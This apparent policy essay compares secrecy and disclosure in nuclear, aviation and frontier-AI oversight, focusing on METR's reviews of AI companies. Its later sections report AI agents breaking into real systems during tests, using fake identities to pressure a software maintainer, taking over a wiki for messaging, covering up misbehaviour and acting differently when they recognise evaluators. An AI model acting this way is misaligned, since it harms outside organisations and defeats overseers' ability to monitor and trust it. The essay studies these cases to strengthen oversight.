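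The ratings are private, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. A poor rating embarrasses them in front of their peers. It can also cost money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the plant owners jointly own, considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums.

The owners have strong reasons to put pressure on one another. If one owner's plant has an accident, the law may require each of the others to contribute more than $150 million per reactor towards the damage. A serious accident could also turn the public against all of them. The sociologist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

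INPO used this pressure at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which it had criticised for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing review of its management, and the company's top two executives soon left. The peer pressure seems to have been much more effective after the regulator closed the plant.

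American reactors have become more reliable since INPO began. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the late 1990s. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners earn more when their reactors keep running, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO. Neither INPO nor the NRC found the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in time. In March 2002, workers discovered that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick.

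The public has little chance of judging INPO's work. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could withhold information a company had provided voluntarily and would not normally publish. People who live near a plant can read the NRC's own inspection reports, but not INPO's rating.

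### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software used only one sensor at a time, so a single fault could trigger it repeatedly. During development, Boeing changed the software to let it move the tail about four times as far as first planned and act at lower speeds. Boeing's pilot manuals did not explain the software.

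The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying an aircraft on its behalf. This gives the agency expertise it lacks, but the employees still work for a company that wants approval quickly. Some of them knew about problems with the 737 MAX and did not tell the FAA. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots would need, by concealing that the plane's MCAS flight-control software could act at low speeds.

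A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Indonesia's investigators published a preliminary report 30 days later, showing that the aircraft had repeatedly pushed its nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. By then Boeing had told airlines about the software involved, and the FAA had ordered them to remind pilots how to respond to such a fault.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the Boeing 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency kept the estimate to itself and let the aircraft fly while Boeing changed the software. A second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019 for much the same reason as the first, killing 157 people. The public learned of the estimate in December 2019, when a congressional committee released it.

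The Indonesian investigators followed Annex 13 almost completely. They published their final report four days before the first anniversary of the crash, and in it they criticised the software's design, Boeing's assumptions about pilots and the certification process. But the second crash had happened seven months earlier. Boeing and the FAA held the evidence that might have prevented it, and none of that evidence was the kind of record that Annex 13 protects. If the FAA had published its estimate in December 2018, airlines and other regulators would have had a much stronger reason to ground the aircraft.

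Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, showed that the rule on comments can fail too. The NTSB agreed that the software had played a central part but thought the report included too little about how the crew had responded. The NTSB published its latest comments itself, complaining that Ethiopia had not attached them in full. Readers therefore had to know about both documents to see the disagreement.

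Congress changed the aircraft certification process in 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems like MCAS, and the agency has more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf.

### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB soon found that there had been plenty of warning. From October 2021 to December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. In 85 of these cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

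This information was in the FAA's own data and in safety reports. Journalists who searched NASA's public database after the collision also found pilots' accounts of close calls with helicopters at the airport. Confidential reporting had worked in that people had voluntarily described the hazard, but nobody at the FAA had put the evidence together and moved the helicopters.

In January 2026 the NTSB blamed the FAA for letting helicopters fly close to the airport with no safeguards to separate them from aeroplanes. It also blamed the agency for failing to review its data and act on recommendations to move the helicopters. The FAA could see the data, so secrecy does not explain this failure. But the agency could have published a monthly count of close calls without identifying any pilot, and airlines and members of Congress could then have pressed it to act.

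The NTSB made 33 recommendations to the FAA after the collision. By law, the Department of Transportation must reply to a recommendation within 90 days and explain any refusal. The NTSB then publicly labels the reply acceptable or unacceptable. In September it found 11 of the FAA's 33 replies unacceptable, according to *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* (Shepardson, 2026).

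The main disagreement was about ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the broadcast positions of nearby aircraft. Homendy said it could have alerted the jet's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The FAA had not agreed to require it. Its administrator said the agency could act without Congress but would prefer that Congress direct it. By then the House and the Senate had passed different safety bills. The FAA had done more on other recommendations, including ordering controllers to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart.

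### Air India 171

An Air India Boeing 787 bound for London crashed seconds after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a preliminary report 30 days later. The bureau reported that both engines' fuel switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" just after take-off. It also described part of the cockpit recording, in which one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel and the other replied that he had not.

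The report did not identify the speakers or quote their exact words. Within days, American newspapers cited unnamed officials who suspected the captain. Homendy, whose agency was taking part in the investigation, called such reports premature and speculative. The captain was dead, and his family could not check the claim because the recording was secret. The AAIB had published one exchange without the rest of the transcript, which let people accuse a pilot without enough evidence to judge the accusation.

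The Federation of Indian Pilots offered a different explanation in June 2026, saying that new simulator data pointed to a massive electrical failure, according to IANS's *Pilots’ body claims electric failure led to Air India Boeing crash* (2026). Nobody outside the investigation can test this claim against the full evidence either.

IANS's *Ahmedabad plane crash* (2026) reported that, on the first anniversary, the AAIB said it was still analysing the evidence and asked people not to speculate, but gave no date for the final report. The captain's father and a safety group have asked India's Supreme Court for an independent, court-supervised inquiry. They argue that the public can't trust the investigation unless someone independent has access to the cockpit recording.

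The AAIB replied that Indian rules place an "absolute statutory prohibition" on giving the recording to the public or any outside committee, according to The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026). The bureau is right about the public, but Annex 13 does not require such a strict rule for a committee that agrees to keep the recording secret. A court could apply the annex's balancing test to such a committee's request.

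In July the government said it would give the court the draft final report in a sealed cover in the first week of October (The Pioneer, *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed*, 2026). On 18 November it asked for another two to three weeks to follow international procedures, and the final report was still not public (Mohanty, *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages*, 2026). The petitioners had objected to the repeated delays (Mehta, *Air India AI 171 Crash*), but the judges agreed to wait.

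A year and a half is not unusual for such a complicated accident, and a rushed report could be wrong. But the delay matters more than it would if the AAIB had published more of its evidence during the investigation. If the cause was electrical, other Boeing 787s might have the same fault.

### What has to be public

Investigators can usually withhold a person's name or voice without hiding the danger that person described. NASA removes identities from reports, and the NTSB publishes a transcript instead of the audio, so others in the industry still learn what they need to change. The final report must also explain the investigators' reasoning, so that a manufacturer or foreign government that disagrees can say exactly where that reasoning fails.

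INPO has had some success without publishing its findings, but its members may have to pay for one another's accidents, and a government regulator inspects the same plants. An industry without these pressures would have less reason to act on unpublished findings.

Publishing a recommendation doesn't ensure that anyone follows it, so investigators have to track the response. The NTSB's labels did not force the FAA to require ADS-B In, but they gave the victims' families and members of Congress a specific refusal to challenge. Outsiders could not challenge the FAA's internal estimate for the 737 MAX because they did not know it existed.

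The investigators also need to be separate from the regulator, whose mistakes may have contributed to the accident. The NTSB began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, alongside the FAA. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, and it was free to blame the FAA for the Washington collision. India's AAIB belongs to the Ministry of Civil Aviation, which also oversees the country's aviation regulator. Its report on Air India 171 may still be correct, but readers have more reason to want a second opinion. The court could get one by letting an independent expert listen to the recording in confidence and say publicly whether the AAIB's transcript is accurate.

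## What outside evaluators have been able to show about frontier AI so far

Since October 2025, METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. It reads material that Anthropic leaves out of the public versions, questions staff, and publishes its opinion of the company's argument. An independent expert could play a similar role for the Air India cockpit recording. In 2026, METR also began gathering its own evidence inside AI companies and investigating incidents.

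### What METR found in the private versions

For the first of these reviews, METR (2025) received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark every conclusion that relied on evidence readers could not see. In March 2026, METR (2026) read five passages missing from the public report on Claude Opus 4.6 and a draft of an internal critique. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. Because only five passages were missing, readers could follow most of the argument themselves and needed METR mainly to tell them whether those passages mattered.

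In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research.

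METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so anyone can see what METR had objected to. But readers saw only a summary of the survey. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave that evidence out. One miscounted answer is a minor error, though it matters more in a small survey, and nobody could have found it by reading the summary.

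On 14 August, Anthropic published its next risk report, which was 186 pages long. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it moderately reassuring, assuming that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst. METR had the private version, so it could test that assumption.

The most important difference it found concerned whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that doubling matters because of a threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous models. Anthropic meets the threshold when its models are improving twice as fast as they ever did for a sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Readers of the public version would have thought the company was below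 that speed, but the private version showed that Anthropic wasn't sure.

METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as Chan and Huamani reported. The correction concerned a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself, but it came on 5 November, 12 weeks after the report. That same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra. Readers still have to rely on METR's account of the private version, though Anthropic has had the chance to contradict it.

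### Agreement for different reasons

In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because of uncertainty rather than new evidence.

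METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 20 October. METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

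The two organisations therefore agreed on "low", but METR's reason is less reassuring. If a model is safe because it is not very capable, its successor may not be safe, whereas good monitoring might also work on the successor. Readers would have missed this if METR had published only its verdict. They know that METR thinks the monitoring is weaker than it looked, but they cannot tell how much weaker without seeing the withheld examples.

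METR's exercise at OpenAI in October left readers with a similar gap. Bot Mutiny notes that the weaknesses METR and Redwood Research found in the monitoring of internal AI agents were in the system as it stood on or before 21 July. The public learned of them in October. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this.

METR has sometimes been able to publish nearly everything important. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of the risk that AI agents inside a company might start operating without its permission. METR stated that none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. It is encouraging that four rivals trusted the same evaluator at the same time. METR's statement also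 suggests that companies redact less about how their agents misbehave than about how fast their research is going.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report covered only the sections on automated research and misalignment, so its agreement on those two sections is not a check on all 186 pages. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

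Anthropic also tried using a model to check the whole draft. According to The Next Web, the company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The check took 24 minutes, faster than any human evaluator could search that much material. An independent evaluator might find the technique useful, but this was an internal check because Anthropic made the model, chose what it could read and wrote its instructions. METR still found afterwards that the published report understated the acceleration.

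### Terms for evaluators inside Anthropic

Six METR employees received the internal access that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Anthropic gave them company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

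Anthropic can, however, require METR to redact sensitive information. METR can tell readers about important redactions, under a policy it published the day before the announcement. Anthropic can therefore remove the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion, though it can't suppress the conclusion itself. A sceptical reader may then dismiss the conclusion as unsupported, and METR can't respond by publishing the evidence.

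METR can afford to turn down work. By August it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its list of updates, and it has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. But no other company can supply Anthropic's data, and according to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR deserves credit for saying so and for criticising them anyway.

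Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, EconoTimes reported. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Repeatable tests are hard to achieve under these terms, because a second team would need the same access METR had to repeat its work.

### The November assessment

METR assessed Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October, starting two months before Anthropic announced the new terms. Its staff put in the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

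METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had since March 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's overall judgement that the pace of progress had roughly doubled also drew on evidence that readers cannot see, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

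METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Only the first would mean that much of the apparent acceleration was not real.

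Scores for unreleased models were probably the most useful information that METR could get only through inside access and was able to describe. They make it much harder to believe that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue this. Including the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

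METR had less evidence about how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, and thought that other factors besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another.

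METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. On the main questions, readers got roughly the following:

| Question | What METR published | What Anthropic kept private |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is progress? | About twice as fast, plus the benchmark analysis | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much is due to AI? | About 80%, as a guess | Much of the reasoning |
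| Will anything slow it down? | METR found no clear bottleneck | Details of the possible bottlenecks |
| What will happen next? | Early signs that AI may soon do important parts of training alone | Forecasts for future models |

Readers can partly check the answer to the first question, because they know which benchmark index METR used and how much the result changes under other assumptions. For the other questions, they rely almost entirely on METR. The finding that there is no bottleneck may be the most important for anyone deciding whether to slow AI development, and it is one of the hardest to check.

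According to Bot Mutiny, METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check during the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but Lifland considers a similar check necessary for nearly any slowdown, and Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown while METR was at work. Because METR disclosed the change, readers at least know not to assume that the check was completed.

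METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work. The case makes it seem realistic that evaluators will end up applying for jobs at the companies they examine, as Karpf predicted, though METR handled the problem openly.

There are some reasons to trust the main estimate despite the redactions. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the evidence seems to have changed their minds. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is weaker support than it might seem, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and investors may like to hear that its models are improving quickly. An evaluator's finding is more convincing when the company would have preferred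 a different one, as with the criticism of Anthropic's monitoring.

### What a reader can do with one number

A published estimate can be useful even without the evidence behind it. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report, used the public version to estimate how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's researchers.

Cotra treats a model's capability as depending on training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so their growth rates add together. If each used to supply half of the total growth, and the total doubles while compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply three times as much growth as they did (1.5 times the old total instead of 0.5). If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they have to supply 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

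Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and only labour increases, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

The result is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff gave in their polls. This is only mildly reassuring, because one figure comes from a very simple model and the other from emoji responses. The calculation also assumes that METR was right to attribute most of the acceleration to AI, and METR's reasons are redacted. Cotra can therefore explain what follows if METR is right, but cannot give readers an independent reason to believe that it is.

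### Models that reached real systems

An evaluator can investigate an incident only if someone has noticed and reported it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research published enough for readers to be fairly confident about how OpenAI's agents had behaved. On 28 July, METR set out the questions an outside investigation should answer and the access it might need. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September about the incident and similar risks across the industry.

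OpenAI was slower to disclose another incident. In early September the public learned that the company's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known many months earlier. The agents had begun using an administrator's name on 26 May, more than three months before the disclosure. Even a thorough investigation of the Hugging Face break-in might not have uncovered the wiki incident.

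According to TechFeed, Anthropic reported on 30 July that it had reviewed its own records of 141,006 cyber evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the live systems of three organisations. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth incident. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

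Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. An evaluator who read 1,000 records at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Spot checks are therefore a poor way to find rare incidents. Evaluators need a way to search all the records, and some assurance that the records are complete. Anthropic has since asked METR to investigate, as TechFeed reported in September. The investigation gives outsiders a chance to check the company's search as well as its explanation.

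During a test run by the British AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to press a real software maintainer on the code-sharing site GitHub to approve malicious code. The institute and Anthropic, the model's developer, both published accounts. Having both is useful because each had some reason to blame the other. Bot Mutiny reports that the institute's investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

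Other companies had similar incidents. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) that Meta had confirmed one, and The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) that Google had too. Companies had probably missed earlier incidents or kept quiet about them until Hugging Face made the subject hard to avoid, given how many disclosures came within a few weeks. METR also checked its own evaluations. At the end of August, it said an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking anyone outside, and promised more detail.

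These disclosures show the public that the problem occurs at more than one company, but not how common it is. The company that reports the most incidents may simply have searched its records most carefully. Those records may also become less reliable. METR warned on 6 October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their tools for observing AI systems as carefully as they protect critical security systems.

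### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job.

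Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to METR can still give it information that the company's rules protect, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against employees who make trouble for it. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the messages, the rules and how OpenAI had dealt with similar violations by other staff.

Either way, the case may make employees more cautious with evaluators. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Evaluators need frank conversations because internal data can be hard to interpret without the people who produced it. In an interview at Anthropic, METR learned that researchers used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. An employee who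 is unsure what the rules allow will probably leave such things out, and the evaluator may not know to ask about them.

OpenAI signed its agreement with METR on 16 November, less than six weeks after announcing the dismissals. METR could help readers judge its first findings by publishing the rules on what OpenAI's staff may tell it, and by saying whether anyone declined to talk.

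## Which features of the older regimes carry over to AI?

Nuclear inspectors, auditors and accident investigators also want frank answers from staff, but they depend on those answers less than METR does because they can weigh uranium, check with a bank or recover a flight recorder. AI companies have been looking to these fields for ideas. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws on eight expert case studies, including civil aviation, nuclear energy and financial services. Whether a method carries over to AI depends on what made it work in its original field.

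### Something to count

The IAEA's accounts can reveal missing plutonium because removing it reduces the stock. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A terabyte of weights can also be sent in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, while a state would need at least a week to turn plutonium metal into bomb components.

In a large reprocessing plant, the accounts of nuclear material are too imprecise to reveal a theft, so inspectors rely more on watching the exits. That method carries over to AI. If a company let data leave its data centre at only one megabyte a second, sending out a terabyte of model weights would take nearly 12 days, giving the company time to notice. An inspector could test the limit without seeing the weights, but would also have to check the doors, because the limit would not stop an employee from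 walking out with a drive.

Chips and data centres are the nearest equivalent to nuclear material. Krawec looked for AI versions of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. One was a hardware inventory, in which companies would list the chips, memory and network equipment in every data centre. Krawec rated its feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand such a list. A shared database of public information about AI was rated the most feasible, since it requires nobody's permission. It could be useful, as outsiders often gave the IAEA its first strong clue to a hidden programme. Krawec also recommends copying the agency's practice of comparing a state's reports with inspectors' findings and all other available information. For AI, a checker might compare a company's list of chips with its electricity use.

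*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes data centre inspections as possible now, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Between visits to nuclear sites, the IAEA relies on more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes similar checks on AI chips. A seal on a rack would show that nobody had removed any chips, but not what the chips were computing.

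Counting chips could support a limit on total computing power, but the limit would need frequent revision because the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, has used 8 kg as its plutonium threshold for decades.

### A standard to check against

Accounting rules give auditors a standard that AI evaluators mostly lack. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy.

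Illinois has auditors check each company against its own published safety framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). This gives auditors something definite to check, but a company can pass by writing an undemanding framework.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of seven American security regimes, describes how the government regulated security at high-risk chemical plants. The government set 18 goals, such as deterring theft, and each plant wrote a plan to meet them. Officials then judged whether the plan was good enough. An official with the same power over AI companies could reject a weak plan. But such rules can become outdated or lapse. The government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade, and the law behind the regime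 lapsed in 2023.

The lack of a standard may not last. Brundage and colleagues point out that the United States began requiring approval of new medicines only after one had killed more than 100 people in 1937. Parts of an AI company could already meet existing standards, because controlling who can log in to a computer is much the same job there as at a bank. No comparable standard exists for loss of control, so Cotra's argument for publishing the evidence is strongest for that risk.

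### Keeping up with the models

Auditors sign a company's accounts once a year. An accident report may take longer, but the wreckage does not change in the meantime. AI models change within weeks. If a developer replaces its main model every two months and an audit takes three months, the finished audit describes a model that customers no longer use.

AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) concludes that slow-changing industries such as nuclear power are probably the wrong place to look for methods. It recommends finance, where risks change quickly, and cybersecurity, where defenders face an opponent. This conclusion is fair for reactor technology, but less so for nuclear inspection. The American regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and Charnock and colleagues note that inspectors also work on site in banks, meat plants and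 drug factories. Resident inspectors suit AI much better than yearly reports because they can examine a new model as soon as it is ready.

Automatic checks are faster still. Companies that handle payment cards have to scan their networks for known weaknesses. But Mitch and colleagues cite tests in which some scanners missed such weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates. Someone would have to test an AI company's automatic checks too, for example by planting a fault and seeing whether the checks detect it.

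Even with faster checks, a public conclusion about a model should name the exact version and expire when the company changes it substantially.

### The power to insist

Treaties, stock-exchange rules and operating licences back the older checkers, while AI companies mostly admit evaluators by choice.

Mitch and colleagues found several regimes in which trusting companies to comply was not enough. American electricity companies had voluntary reliability and security standards for years, but some did not fully follow them. The industry's standards body asked for legal powers and got them in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. Health companies assessed their own protection of patient data until officials audited a sample and found widespread failures. In 2019 auditors found that some defence contractors that had vouched for their own security had not even set up two-step login.

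The health companies and contractors assessed themselves, which is worse than inviting an outside evaluator such as METR. The electricity case is closer to AI because many companies cooperated, but one careless company could still endanger the whole grid.

Pressure can also come from business partners. To take payment cards, a shop has to follow security rules that the card industry wrote and enforces itself. Large customers and insurers could make similar demands of AI companies, though they would probably care more about their own losses than about a catastrophe that affects everyone.

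Lawmakers have been slow to require safety audits of AI developers. New York passed an audit requirement and then dropped it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers there will only have to report how far outside evaluators were involved. Illinois kept its requirement, but the audits do not begin until January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). If Anthropic goes public before then, American law will require an audit of its accounts but not of its safety claims.

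In the RAND study, Mitch and colleagues could not establish which regimes made companies most secure, because too little of the data is public. They can show that companies often break rules when nobody checks compliance, but not that the rules work when companies follow them.

### Who can judge the evidence?

In 2024 Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American. They scored each for how uncertain and harmful the risks were, how sensitive the information was and how much it cost to check a claim. Governments did more of the auditing themselves where these scores were high, as in aviation and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, and left more to private auditors in accounting and radio equipment. Stein and colleagues would divide AI audits the same way, leaving most audits of management and security to private firms.

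They also counted the government staff involved, about 1,800 in aviation and 1,200 in medical devices. After adjusting for the size of each industry, they estimated that a country like the United States would need hundreds of people to audit AI. CAISI, the federal testing centre, has a budget of $10 million, which would pay for 50 people at $200,000 each. The estimate is rough and assumes an AI industry worth $25 billion, a figure that is far too low today.

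The study describes how governments divide the work but doesn't assess which division works best. Private and public oversight have both failed, as when private auditors missed Enron's debts and a public regulator approved the 737 MAX. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision because they doubt that governments can hire and keep enough AI specialists. They also say this arrangement would avoid giving one institution too much power over AI.

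Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because it cannot audit a role that none of its members can do. The NTSB has never met that standard and borrows experts from the companies involved. AI evaluators could do the same, and Chiodo agrees that they need access to people more than to documents. But he and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, worry that auditors who share an office with the staff will become their friends and find it hard to criticise them. This is less of a risk for NTSB investigators, who leave when the case is over.

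AI can do some of the reading for short-staffed evaluators. METR and Redwood Research used it this way at OpenAI, but Charnock and colleagues describe the agents they relied on as often unreliable.

### Models that notice who is asking

AI models may answer differently depending on who is testing them, whereas uranium gives the same reading whoever measures it. In an experiment reported in August, the research group Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who they appeared to be talking to. When that person seemed to be an employee of an AI company, the models tended to give more cautious answers and to reason longer and more critically, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, which makes the problem harder to detect.

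The closest precedent comes from the car industry, where Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect a laboratory emissions test and pollute less until it ended. Researchers found the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Chiodo similarly wants evaluators to sample a model's behavior when it has not detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use don't help anticipate new problems. Evaluators can therefore use such samples to check test results, but not to replace the tests.

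### When the verdict itself helps attackers

If an AI evaluator announces that a new model can break into hospital networks, criminals learn which model to steal and which targets to try with the models they already have. A nuclear inspector's public conclusion, by contrast, doesn't help anyone build a bomb. The closest case among the older regimes is a bank's confidential rating, which could start a run on the bank if it became public.

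Anthropic has dealt with this by helping defenders before it publishes or at the same time. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes what the model could do, came out the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a project that uses the model to secure important software. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reported that before publishing an attack on one algorithm, Anthropic told the algorithm's designers and coordinated with government and industry. In both cases Anthropic, the model's developer, decided who would be told first.

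*Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) argues that software makers should publish the threats they have considered, because outsiders can point out any they have missed. It also argues that describing protections in general terms does little harm, though it accepts that publication could alert attackers to a threat the maker had overlooked. The argument is convincing for a flaw that the maker can fix quickly, but less so for a model's skill at hacking, which can threaten thousands of organisations at once.

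Every test needs a public verdict, in standard wording and on a date fixed beforehand. If evaluators announced only good results, attackers could infer a bad result from a missing announcement.

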